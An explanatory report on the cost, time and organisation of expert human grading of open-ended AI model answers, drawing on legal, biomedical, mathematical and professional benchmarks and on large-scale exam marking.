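# Expert Grading of Open-Ended AI Answers for Very Large Question Sets

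## What expert grading is and when it is needed

In expert grading, specialists judge the answers that AI models write. These expert graders have professional or doctoral-level knowledge of the subject, so lawyers grade legal answers and biologists grade biology answers. Researchers and AI companies use their judgements to measure how well a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) answers questions that need a page or more of reasoning. Specialists are scarce and read slowly, while the largest question sets have more than ten thousand questions, and each new model produces a new set of answers to grade.

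Expert graders assess answers to questions like this one, from the writing part of the Japanese bar exam. A, a produce dealer with a single truck, agrees to buy five kilograms of matsutake mushrooms from B for 500,000 yen. B is to hand them over at a warehouse on a set night in exchange for payment. After several more facts, the candidate must decide whether B's claim for the price is justified and give reasons. The question comes from a collection by Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*. They gave 21 questions from the collection to three AI models under three sets of instructions, and seven law faculty members graded the 189 answers.

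A computer that compares answers with a model solution word by word can misgrade them, because a sound answer may share few words with the solution and an unsound one may differ from it by a single "not". Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of legal grading, cites a test on legal summaries in which ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap, had a correlation of only 0.13 to 0.21 with experts' scores, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

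A layperson could not do the job either. The models in the Japanese study, all from 2024 and early 2025 and well behind those of late 2026, cited court precedents 441 times. A law graduate checked every citation and found 295 of them false or misquoted. Without that check, the answers look learned, which can sway a grader. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes human evaluators who took dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

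The same problem occurs in biology in a subtler form. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The model stated that efficacy "remained ∼91%" and gave the identifier of a published paper. The figure is roughly right, but the paper is an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

### The terms

An *open-ended answer* is a free-form response with no fixed answer key, such as an explanation, a plan, a proof or a report. A *grade* is one grader's judgement of one answer. If one professor gives an answer on the mushroom sale 40 points out of 100 and a colleague gives it 55, that answer has two grades.

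Graders often work from a *rubric*, a written list of what an answer should and should not contain, with points for each item. Each item is a *criterion*, which the grader marks as met or not met. For the mushrooms, one criterion might award five points for deciding whether B did everything the contract required for delivery, and another might deduct five for citing a precedent that does not exist. Real rubrics are longer. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses 26 items for summaries of legal cases, including the cause of action and the remedy the claimant seeks.

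*Pointwise grading* means scoring one answer by itself, on a scale or against a rubric. For example, three lawyers graded 50 exam answers from 0 to 10 for *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025). In a *pairwise comparison*, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, without having to rate either one.

An *automated grader* is a language model instructed or trained to grade answers. A *reference grade* is an expert grade, or several combined, used to check another grader's work. Fan and colleagues took the average of two lawyers' scores as the reference and tested whether the automated grader or the third lawyer came closer to it. A *reference answer*, by contrast, is a model solution that an expert writes before grading starts.

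"Expert" is a loose term. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares near-experts with deep experts in the topic of a research report. When graders saw that an automated grader had disagreed with them, both groups stood by their own judgement about equally often. But the near-experts were much more willing to adopt the automated grader's judgement, while the deep experts tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. Agreement with "experts" may therefore mean different things in different studies, depending on who did the grading.

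### Three levels of throughput

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) presents laboratory-biology tasks for AI systems that use software tools, and ranks scoring methods by throughput, the number of answers each can score in a given time. Scoring by a computer program comes first. For example, one task is to write a script that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA, and a program can run the script in a simulator and check the volumes, reagents and incubation. Where the output does not allow this, the next best option is a validated method of grading by a language model. Scoring by human experts comes last, "in the worst case", and then with a clear rubric that leaves as little as possible to opinion.

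Checking for errors like the misplaced vaccine citation involves all three levels. Jeong audited 4,863 citations from three models. A program can check whether a citation's identifier leads to a real record, and only about 0.7% did not. Checking whether the paper supports the claim requires reading, so Jeong had a language model compare each claim with the paper's title and abstract. That model marked 15.9% of the real citations as pointing to the wrong paper, while a second model, from another company, marked 10.6%.

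People without medical expertise then checked a small sample and flagged fewer errors than the models did. Their agreement with the automated verdicts was 0.29 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.755 between the two models. Jeong has put off the check by medical experts, so we don't yet know which verdicts are closest to the truth. The program settled existence, but the models gave two different estimates of support, and an expert is hard to replace in judging which to believe.

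Faster grading methods thus tend to be less credible. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic, describes programs as fast, cheap and reproducible graders that reject valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. It describes language models as able to handle free-form text but in need of calibration against people, and human graders as the "gold standard" but slow. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, likewise treats expert grading as often the most credible method for complicated tasks.

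A strong preference for automatic scoring also changes which questions people ask. Liu and colleagues concede that an AI system can largely solve their tasks by writing code, and that the parts of the work that involve no code still need better tests. Anthropic's developer documentation advises preferring many questions with slightly weaker automatic grading to fewer graded by hand. That seems right when the automatic grading is only slightly weaker, but word overlap is close to noise as a measure of a legal opinion, and adding questions does not fix that.

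### Why not multiple choice?

Many widely used tests are multiple-choice and need no grader. One reason to write open-ended questions instead is that the options can hint at the answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a well-known test with ten options per question, it was right 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Wrong options evidently differ from right ones in ways unrelated to the subject.

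Multiple-choice questions also give too much credit for partial knowledge. Fan and colleagues took 385 law questions, each with five statements to judge, and varied how many options the model saw. Each option was one combination of verdicts on the five statements, so there were 32 possible options. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with four options and 36% with all 32, a drop of 33 points. Blind guessing accounts for at most 22 of those points, because the chance of guessing correctly falls from one in four to one in 32. Elimination, which open questions don't allow, probably explains the rest. With four options, a model that is sure of one or two statements can often rule out the wrong options, whereas with all 32 it must judge all five statements correctly.

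Models can also recognise some correct answers that they cannot produce. Chandak and colleagues gave a model the hardest problems in a mathematics test, once with options and once without. The two sets of results agreed poorly on which problems it could solve, and 85% of the errors in the multiple-choice results credited the model with a problem it could not solve without the options. Results in law show a similar gap. According to Nagl, GPT-4 placed at about the 42nd percentile on the essays of the US bar exam and the 62nd on the exam as a whole. In another study, law students who had GPT-4's help rose 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but did not improve on essays.

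Published answer keys are another concern, because a model may have seen the key in its training data and recite it. The open-ended format doesn't prevent this by itself, since sample solutions get published too. Using unpublished material helps. For a test in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures they had used, altered any that came from a publication, and based 156 troubleshooting questions on them. Jeong goes further and asks questions that nobody has answered yet, which means there is no key to leak but also none for the grader to use.

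Not every open question needs an expert. Chandak and colleagues show that when a question has one short correct answer, a language model can compare a free-form reply with that answer about as reliably as a person can. Experts are needed most when answers are long, when several different solutions are acceptable, or when nobody yet knows the solution.

### How large the sets have become

Sets of such questions used to be small enough for a few specialists to read every answer, as the seven Japanese law teachers did with 27 answers each. Ruan and colleagues collected 1,050 tasks across nine fields. Scale AI's *PRBench* (2025) has 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria in total. Fan and colleagues' set has 2,841 open-ended law questions.

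OpenBioRQ holds 12,553 unsolved biomedical questions in 12 domains. An automated pipeline wrote the questions, so the set could grow this large without taking much human time. The pipeline pulled gaps in knowledge out of research papers, trial registries and official lists of research priorities, then rewrote each as a question meant to make sense on its own. In a sample of 500, about 85% did. One answer from each of five models would make 62,765 answers to grade. Jeong has language models grade the answers against a checklist for each question, and even so reports the main comparison of models on the 657 hardest questions.

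Suppose five models each answer 10,000 open-ended questions, and every answer needs two expert grades. Experts would then have to give 100,000 grades for 50,000 answers, and each grade might take 15 minutes.

### Three purposes of grading

Whether anyone needs all 100,000 depends on what the grades are for. They may be used to find a model's average score, compare two models, or judge each answer. The Japanese bar exam data suit some of these purposes better than others.

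Estimating a model's average score takes the fewest grades. A random sample of a few hundred answers per model is often enough, because random errors in individual grades largely cancel out. A grader's overall strictness does not cancel out, because it affects all of that grader's scores. In the study by Choi and colleagues, one expert graded each subject, and average scores ranged from 0.7 to 18.3 out of 100 in civil law and from 17.0 to 51.3 in constitutional law. The models may have been worse at civil law, or the civil law grader may have been stricter. There is no way to tell with only one grader per subject, and having the same graders grade more answers would not help.

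Comparing two models avoids much of this difficulty, as long as the same people grade both models on the same questions, because a strict grader is strict with both. When the prompt included the relevant statutes, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o in all seven subjects, so seven experts, each with their own standard, ranked the two models in the same order. The number of grades needed to tell two models apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between their scores, so a one-point gap takes about 400 times as many grades as a 20-point gap.

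Pairwise comparison suits this purpose well. Nagl describes an experiment in which practising attorneys judged answers written at three levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Their pairwise choices correlated with the true order at 0.91, while their rubric scores correlated at only 0.15. The result probably overstates how well the method works, because the better answers were written to be better in every respect, which is seldom true of real answers. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of models. Five models form ten pairs, so comparing every pair on 10,000 questions would take 100,000 comparisons, each with two answers to read.

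Giving a verdict on each answer is the most demanding purpose of expert grading. It is needed when an examiner must pass or fail a script, when a developer wants to find and fix particular failures, or when someone needs reference grades to test an automated grader. Sampling doesn't help, because answers outside the sample get no verdict. An error in one grade also makes that answer's result wrong, and grades on other answers can't offset it. Nagl notes that if every grade were three points too high, the ranking would stay the same but the decisions on who passes could be wrong. In the real Japanese exam, a score below 25 means instant failure. The models' answers averaged 25.6, so a slightly stricter or more lenient professor could have changed the verdict on any answer near the line. Anyone who wants verdicts on all 50,000 answers in the round-numbered case has to grade all 50,000, and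 can reduce only how much of that grading the experts do.

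## What expert grading costs in hours and money

The time that experts need to grade a set of answers follows from five numbers:

hours = questions × models × answers per question × grades per answer × minutes per grade ÷ 60

The third number is how many times each model answers each question. Collecting one answer costs the least, but a model can do well on one attempt and badly on the next, so some evaluators collect several. In the example of 10,000 questions and five models, with one answer per question, the formula gives 10,000 × 5 × 1 × 2 × 15 ÷ 60, or 25,000 hours.

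The grading takes about 12 person-years, based on the 2,080-hour work year that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics treats as typical (40 hours a week with no holidays). At an assumed price of $100 an hour, it costs $2.5 million. Specialists usually have other jobs, so they might grade for only ten hours a week. At that rate, a hundred of them would finish in 25 weeks. Each additional model adds 5,000 hours and $500,000.

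*Eye of Judgement* (2025) describes POLLUX, an evaluation of language models in Russian for which experts spent 24,447 hours on grading, about as many as in the example. Each answer took them 50 minutes, because they scored it on about 16 criteria at 3.1 minutes each. The hours therefore covered only about 29,000 gradings of a whole answer, compared with 100,000 in the example. Grading cost $262,316, roughly a tenth of the example's $2.5 million, because the experts earned an average of $10.73 an hour.

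### Costs beyond the grading hours

The formula leaves out the work of recruiting and training graders, writing rubrics, building software and checking the grades. Some of this work costs the same however many answers there are. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges grade 5,062 mathematical proofs by AI models in four weeks. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. One judge coordinated the work, and a developer maintained a web interface built for the project. Four judges first graded about 300 proofs in a pilot, which exposed gaps in the instructions.

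Other costs grow with the number of graders or grades. Five hours of training for each of the hundred experts in the example would add 500 hours, or 2%. Dekoninck and colleagues had a second judge grade about 10% of the proofs to see how often judges agreed, which adds about 10% to the grading hours. (The example's budget already includes a second grade for every answer.) Employing a coordinator and a developer on the example for a full year at $100 an hour each would add $416,000, or 17%. Fixed costs add more per grading hour on small projects. A $100,000 interface adds $4 per hour to a project with 25,000 grading hours, but $200 per hour to one with 500.

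Checking can also take more time as models improve. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and product design, and had evaluators compare the results with professionals' work. The researchers built a platform that displays dozens of file types, made training videos, and revised the instructions until evaluators agreed on at least 85% of a trial set. They also audited every case in which an evaluator judged the AI's work as good as the professional's. This took little time because the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects, or about six. At a 40% success rate, they would have had 96 cases to audit.

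### Human grading in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-documented cases of large-scale expert grading. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Each task requires a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing, and many come with reference files. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a professional needs about seven hours to complete one. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten applicants to write tasks, and successful candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

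Human grading covered a subset of 220 tasks, five from each occupation. Graders who worked in the task's occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranked the deliverables from best to worst, and wrote detailed reasons. The main results come from comparisons between a model's deliverable and a human professional's. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI removed the models' names from the file names but didn't change the deliverables' style, which revealed some of the models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

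Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Patwardhan and colleagues report that a comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model would take about a person-year. The seven models in the study had 13,860 comparisons in total. The same design applied to all 1,320 tasks would take 11,880 comparisons per model, or at least 5.7 person-years at an hour each.

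These totals may be too high, because a grader who ranks several deliverables together reads the request and the reference files only once. If each grader ranked all three of a model's attempts along with the professional's version, 660 sittings would yield the 1,980 comparisons. In that case, if the hour covers a whole sitting, the total falls by two thirds.

Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, according to OpenAI's software. The overall average is nearer an hour, probably because experts who return to a task already know its files. At the median wage for each occupation, a first review costs $86, or about $47 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues say this probably understates the market cost of such experienced people. If every comparison took as long as a first review, grading one model on the full set would take about 21,600 hours and cost $1 million.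 The example needs only slightly more hours, even though it has more than seven times as many questions and five models. OpenAI lists cost among the study's limitations and offers an automated grader as an imperfect substitute.

### How long one grade takes

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, a mix of trained workers and subject experts, had a similar job to GDPval's graders but took only 11.4 minutes on average. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The evaluators were faster partly because Mazeika and colleagues asked them to spend no more than 20 minutes on a project and to stop once they found a flaw that made the work unusable. Such flaws were common. Almost 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files, and some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. GDPval's graders more often had to choose between two usable pieces of work, because the best model,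 Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6% of cases.

Mazeika and colleagues expected grading times to rise as AI work improved. Models have improved much since then, so 11.4 minutes is probably too low for planning an evaluation today. Evaluators already needed 17.4 minutes to compare two AI deliverables, using the professional's version as a guide.

In mathematics, weak answers aren't much faster to grade than strong ones, because a wrong proof can look right until the reader reaches the faulty step. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded proofs by five models on 272 university-level problems. They spent over 1,000 hours on about 1,360 proofs, an average of at least 44 minutes each. Most proofs were meant to have two graders, which suggests 22 minutes or more per grade. The graders also justified each score and marked where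 each error occurred.

The judges of the Open Proof Corpus worked at least as fast. They gave about 5,570 grades in four weeks, including second grades. Even if all 13 had worked 40 hours a week, they would have had only 22 minutes per grade. Their job was simpler, because they marked each proof correct or incorrect with a short justification, and most of the problems were at high-school level. They also had the official solution when one was available.

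Research-level proofs need even closer reading. In the second round of First Proof, a test built on research problems with unpublished solutions, four AI systems produced 39 proofs of ten results. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), every proof received at least two reports from referees in the field, so the round took at least 78 reports. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) quotes a referee who found that one passage gave a misleading description of the proof's strategy but played no part in the argument, a judgment that requires following the whole proof.

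Lawyers can be much quicker. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, ran the experiment with practising attorneys that Nagl describes. The attorneys took a median of 4.73 minutes to score a document against a rubric and 1.92 minutes to choose between two documents. The second figure somewhat understates the time needed to compare two unfamiliar documents, because each attorney compared all three pairs from a set of three and so had already read both documents by the third pair. Yang and colleagues add that the attorneys may have saved time with shortcuts such as preferring the longer document.

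A planner should also use average times rather than medians, because a few slow grades add many hours. An estimate based on the medians in the attorneys' experiment comes to about 170 hours. The actual total was 242 hours, even after Yang and colleagues excluded 56 records longer than half an hour.

Judging an answer on many separate points takes longer than judging it as a whole. Experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* needed 45 to 50 minutes to rank three research reports, but 90 minutes when they also scored each report on separate qualities. In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), AI agents tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The rubrics contain 8,316 criteria, or about 416 per paper, each narrow enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. Grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours. At 20 hours per attempt, each criterion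 would take just under three minutes, close to the 3.1 minutes in POLLUX. Grading all 360 attempts from the main experiment by hand would have taken at least 7,200 hours, even though the test has only 20 tasks.

Reading the background material can take a grader longer than reading the answer. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) reports that junior physicians took a median of 10.93 minutes to rate an AI summary of a patient's notes, and senior physicians took 9.82, including the time to read the notes. A typical summary had about 330 words, which most people can read in two minutes, so reading the notes and rating the summary must have taken most of the time.

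Grading is at least as fast when the answers are short and there is little background to read. In *Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models* (2025), human graders needed about 9.6 minutes to score a student's written reflection against a rubric. The annotators in *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), who were fluent English speakers but not specialists, took a median of 82 seconds to judge a piece of feedback on a story.

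| What the grader judged | Minutes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a story (non-specialists) | 1.4 (median) | *Help Me Write a Story* |
| Two legal documents, compared | 1.9 (median) | Yang and colleagues |
| One legal document, with a rubric | 4.7 (median) | Yang and colleagues |
| A student's reflection, with a rubric | 9.6 (average) | *Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models* |
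| A summary of patient notes | 9.8 to 10.9 (medians) | *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* |
| A freelance project, AI against human | 11.4 (average) | Mazeika and colleagues |
| A freelance project, AI against AI | 17.4 (average) | Mazeika and colleagues |
| A competition proof | 22 at most (derived) | Dekoninck and colleagues |
| A university-level proof | about 22 or more (derived) | Gonzalez and colleagues |
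| Three research reports, ranked | 45 to 50 (average) | *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* |
| Three research reports, ranked and scored on separate qualities | 90 (average) | *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* |
| An answer in Russian, on about 16 criteria | 50 (average) | *Eye of Judgement* |
| A professional deliverable, AI against human | over 60 (average); 109 on first review | Patwardhan and colleagues |
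| An attempt to reproduce a research paper | 1,200 or more ("tens of hours") | Starace and colleagues |

The 15 minutes in the example are therefore enough to grade an answer of a page or two with modest background reading, but not a professional deliverable, and probably not a hard proof.

### What experts earn and what evaluators pay

Advertised rates for this kind of work vary widely. In October 2026 the trade outlet PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to help train and grade AI models. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, compares rates on hiring platforms' public job boards. On 4 December 2026, the median rate for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. These advertised rates don't show how many hours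 of work experts actually get.

Research papers that state what experts received mostly give lower figures. The specialists who ranked research reports for *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, most of them computer scientists, earned $31 an hour on average. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), nurses and a doctor received $50 for every ten replies they wrote to patients' messages, which the researchers expected to take an hour. Although they were paid for writing answers, grading requires the same kind of expert. At the top of the range, *Metric Match* (2026) cites a cost of up to $500 an hour for labelling by cancer specialists.

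Japanese physicians received about 860,000 yen for work on *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical test for language models. The plan allowed for 80 hours, which comes to 10,750 yen an hour. The physicians wrote and reviewed test cases and did not grade answers, but the plan allowed 15 minutes per review, the same as for a grade in the example.

An evaluator who hires experts through a platform or staffing company pays more than the experts receive. The $100 an hour in the example is what the evaluator pays, so if the company keeps 30%, the experts receive $70. For the experts to receive $100, the evaluator would have to pay $143 an hour, and the 25,000 hours in the example would cost $3.6 million instead of $2.5 million.

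Published cost estimates often differ from what the graders were paid. GDPval's figure of $86 per review is based on what people in each occupation typically earn, not on what OpenAI paid its graders. Yang and colleagues valued their attorneys' 242 hours at $48,500, or $200 an hour. They counted $1,000 an hour for attorneys at two large law firms and $125 for those recruited through the data company Snorkel AI. These rates imply that the law firms' attorneys gave only about 21 hours but account for 43% of the value. Those attorneys took part through their firms' pro bono programmes, so the actual spending was lower. Another team that copied the design without donated time could face a much larger bill than the original team did.

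### Which factor matters most

Because the formula multiplies its factors, doubling any one of them doubles the hours. Some factors are more uncertain than others, and an evaluator can reduce some further than others. Each row of the next table changes one thing in the example, except the row that uses GDPval's three answers and three grades.

| Version of the example | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
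| As assumed | 25,000 | $2.5 million |
| One grade per answer | 12,500 | $1.25 million |
| Three answers per question, three grades each | 112,500 | $11.25 million |
| 5 minutes per grade | 8,333 | $0.83 million |
| 60 minutes per grade | 100,000 | $10 million |
| $24 an hour | 25,000 | $0.6 million |
| $300 an hour | 25,000 | $7.5 million |
| 500 questions | 1,250 | $0.125 million |

Minutes per grade matters most for predicting the cost. Even without PaperBench, expert times vary more than fiftyfold, from about two minutes to 109, while pay varies about twelvefold between platforms in the same broad field. An evaluator can ask for a quote on pay before starting, and can run a pilot to measure the time for a new kind of answer, which nobody can quote. Fifty trial grades in the example would take about 12.5 hours and cost $1,250. If the times vary so much that their standard deviation equals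 their average, the pilot's estimate will typically be off by about 14%, which is accurate enough to tell a $2.5 million project from a $10 million one.

Models produce answers so cheaply that it is easy to underestimate how many will need grading. An AI deliverable in the Remote Labor Index cost $2.34 on average, which would buy less than a minute and a half of an expert's time at $100 an hour. In First Proof's third round, one set-up made a single call to OpenAI's Astra model for each of ten research problems, at a total cost of $36. Adding models or repeated attempts therefore adds little to the cost of producing answers, but each new answer adds to the grading time. *JHealthBench-L* collected 15,054 responses from 26 models and used other models to grade them. Having one physician spend 15 minutes grading each response would have taken about 3,760 hours, or 47 times the physician hours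 in the project's plan.

An evaluator who only wants average scores can reduce the cost most by grading fewer questions. Grading 500 questions instead of 10,000 cuts the hours by 95%, while dropping the second grade cuts them by half. Without the cut in questions, 100,000 grades would take 3,200 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, even at the attorneys' 1.92 minutes per judgement, the fastest expert time in the table.

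## Organising many graders to work through a large set

If a hundred experts share the 100,000 grades in the example, each gives 1,000. Someone has to find those experts, check that they apply the same standard, send every answer to two of them and combine their scores. Few AI evaluators have organised grading on this scale, but examination boards do it every summer.

The largest exercise in the United States is the AP Reading, where teachers and professors called readers score the written parts of exams for Advanced Placement (AP), a programme of university-level courses for school students. The College Board's *AP Reading 2025 Is Under Way* (2025) reports more than 30,000 readers and about 25 million responses in two and a half weeks of June. The College Board's *2025 AP Exams* (2025) reports slightly more readers but only "more than 20 million" responses. In England, the exam regulator,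 Ofqual (2025), counted over 17 million scripts and about 73,000 examiner contracts in summer 2025 for GCSEs, taken at 16, and A levels, taken at 18.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller operation in unusual detail, the pilot of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. This benchmark is a set of open-ended questions for judging whether an AI model could help someone misuse bacteria. Fifteen experts graded 942 of one model's answers.

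| Operation | Graders | Work to grade | Per grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Reading, 2025 | over 30,000 | about 25 million responses | about 830 responses |
| GCSE, AS and A level exams in England, summer 2025 | about 73,000 contracts | over 17 million scripts | about 230 scripts |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark pilot | 15 | 942 answers | 200 to 400 answers |
| The example | 100 | 50,000 answers | 1,000 grades |

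AP readers, whom the testing organisation ETS recruits, earn $30 an hour. ETS's *Frequently Asked Questions About General AP Reading Information* treats 40 hours as the normal amount of work. At that rate, 30,000 readers work 1.2 million hours and earn $36 million, which comes to about three minutes and $1.44 per response. The example needs 25,000 hours, which 625 AP readers could supply in a week. Its volume is therefore manageable, and the obstacle is that its graders are scarcer than teachers and each of their grades costs $25.

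### Recruiting and qualifying graders

*Description of the marking process used in external exams in general qualifications* (2014) explains that English exam boards use the number of entries to forecast, at least six months ahead, how many examiners they need. They first approach people who have marked the same paper well before, and they recruit more than they need because some will drop out and the boards will stop others from marking. An AI evaluator has less warning, since nobody publishes release dates for new models six months ahead, so a standing pool of graders makes more sense than a fresh search each time. Spare graders also matter, because if ten of the hundred experts in the example left halfway through, 5,000 grades would be missing.

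Eligibility for exam marking depends mostly on teaching experience. According to the College Board's *Professional Learning* page, university readers must be active faculty, or graduate students who have taught a comparable course within the past three years. Examiners in England average 20 years of teaching experience, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026). Recruiting was harder for Ackerman and colleagues. To judge both the science and the practicalities in an answer, they needed people with doctoral-level training in microbiology or a related science, people who knew biosecurity and biodefence, and people who understood how terrorists and states run covert operations.

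Cambridge International's *Producing assessments* describes a "standardisation" exercise in which examiners show that they apply the mark scheme as the principal examiner does. Every examiner, however experienced, has to pass it for each exam paper and each exam season before marking live scripts. A school newspaper article, The Glen Echo's *Inside AP scoring* (2026), describes a similar check in the United States. Readers score 18 sample essays on the first day, and the organisers send home anyone who hasn't met the official standard after three attempts.

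In the biothreat pilot, the experts were briefed on the project and the grading process, and the grading software gave them detailed guidance. Ackerman and colleagues mention no practice test. A test of 18 practice answers, at 15 minutes each, would have taken each expert 4.5 hours. That fits within the five hours of training per expert allowed for earlier, at about 2% of the grading budget.

It is less clear what an AI evaluator should do with an expert who fails. A veteran reader quoted in The Glen Echo recalls graders who object that they wouldn't give credit for an answer in their own class, but must give it anyway to be fair to the student. That is right for an exam, where the mark scheme defines what counts as correct. On a hard research question, the mark scheme may be wrong, and an expert who departs from it may be the first to notice the error. So it seems wise to ask for the expert's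 reasons before removing them, and to choose practice answers on which several senior experts already agree.

### Assigning the answers

Ackerman and colleagues used software to assign answers to experts. The organiser enters the answers, the number of experts and the number of grades each answer should get, and the program assigns the answers in random batches so that no expert receives the same answer twice. Random assignment prevents one strict grader from getting, say, all the answers on a single topic.

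The number of grades per answer isn't reported, but it can be estimated from the workload. Fifteen experts grading about 200 to 400 answers each would produce 3,000 to 6,000 grades, or about 3.2 to 6.4 per answer, compared with two in the example.

If the experts come from different professions and questions are assigned purely at random, a microbiologist may have to judge whether a plan for a covert operation is realistic. An evaluator whose questions span ten fields would do better to sort questions and experts by field, and randomise only within each field. This makes staffing less flexible, because lawyers with spare time can no longer cover for a shortage of chemists.

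English exam boards typically split each script into questions, and each examiner marks many students' answers to the same question (*How GCSE and A level grading works*, 2025). The examiner has to master only one part of the mark scheme, and a harsh examiner takes a few marks off each student on one question instead of lowering marks across the whole paper.

The same idea works for AI answers if one expert grades all five models' answers to a question. Suppose the expert spends five of the 15 minutes per grade reading the question and the background material. Grading the five answers together takes 55 minutes, because the expert reads that material only once, compared with 75 minutes when a different person grades each answer. Across the whole example, this cuts the total from 25,000 hours to about 18,300. It also makes the models easier to compare, since all five are graded with the same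 strictness. The risk is that a mediocre answer looks good straight after a terrible one, so the order should vary from question to question. The grader also shouldn't see the models' names.

Exam boards gain far more from this arrangement than an AI evaluator can. Best of SNO's *What is it like to be an AP reader*, a piece of student journalism, describes readers who often score more than a thousand answers to one question. In England, 17 million scripts came from 1,430 question papers, or almost 12,000 scripts per paper. A board can therefore justify spending a day teaching people to mark a single question. The example has 10,000 questions with only five answers each, so it would not be worth having a grader mark 18 practice answers for each question.

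This seems to me the most important difference between marking exams and grading AI models, and it changes what training has to achieve.

Experts who will see 10,000 different questions have to practise the rules that apply to all of them, such as how many points to deduct for a false citation or whether a correct answer with a faulty argument can pass. They also need a way to report cases the rules don't cover. According to The Glen Echo, AP leaders read samples before scoring starts, find the questions that students consistently misread and decide which of those answers deserve credit. With five answers per question, graders will often discover such problems only after grading has begun. Somebody then has to make a ruling, tell the other graders and send back any earlier answers it affects for regrading.

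### Scales and software

Each expert in the biothreat pilot scored every answer on five scales:

- accuracy, from 0 to 10
- completeness, from 0 to 10
- novelty, from 0 to 5
- likelihood that the user would accept the answer, from 0 to 100
- safety, from 0 to 10

At five scores per grade, 3,000 to 6,000 grades meant 15,000 to 30,000 scores. On the three scales that run to 10, each even-numbered score had a written description. On the accuracy scale, a 6 meant a mostly accurate answer with at least one significant error, and an 8 allowed only minor errors.

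Two of the scales are easy to misread. On the safety scale, 10 means the most dangerous kind of answer, so an expert who goes by the name alone will score it backwards. The acceptance scale has a less obvious problem. Ackerman and colleagues describe it as an estimate of how likely a general user would be to accept the answer, but the question on the scale is how likely "you" would be to accept it. A grader with a doctorate will reject a plausible falsehood that an ordinary user would believe, so the two versions can produce different scores. A short practice round followed by a discussion would probably have exposed both problems.

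The pilot also compared two grading tools. Twelve experts used Tool A, a database that displayed all the answers at once. They found it hard to navigate and the longer answers hard to read. The other three tried Tool B, a prototype that displayed one answer at a time. A bug made it skip some answers, and it showed formatting marks as raw symbols. All three eventually moved to Tool A and graded the skipped answers there, two of them after Tool B had run out of answers to display.

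No work was lost, because Ackerman and colleagues had put as few people as possible on the prototype, prepared backup copies of Tool A for them and transferred their scores. They still regard one answer at a time as the better design. At the scale of the example, good software would soon pay for itself, because a clumsy screen that adds one minute to each of 100,000 grades adds 1,667 hours of work, at a cost of about $167,000.

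Ackerman and colleagues don't report grading hours. At 15 minutes per grade, the pilot would have taken 750 to 1,500 hours, or 50 to 100 per expert. At the 4.7 minutes that attorneys needed to score a legal document, it would have taken 235 to 470 hours. Anyone repeating the pilot could time a few dozen grades first to get a narrower estimate than this sixfold range.

### Checking graders while they work

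A grader who passes the test on the first day can still drift from the scoring standard. AP readers have little time to drift because their reading period lasts seven days, including compulsory ETS training on the first day. The hundred experts in the example would have much more time, since they would be grading for 25 weeks at ten hours a week.

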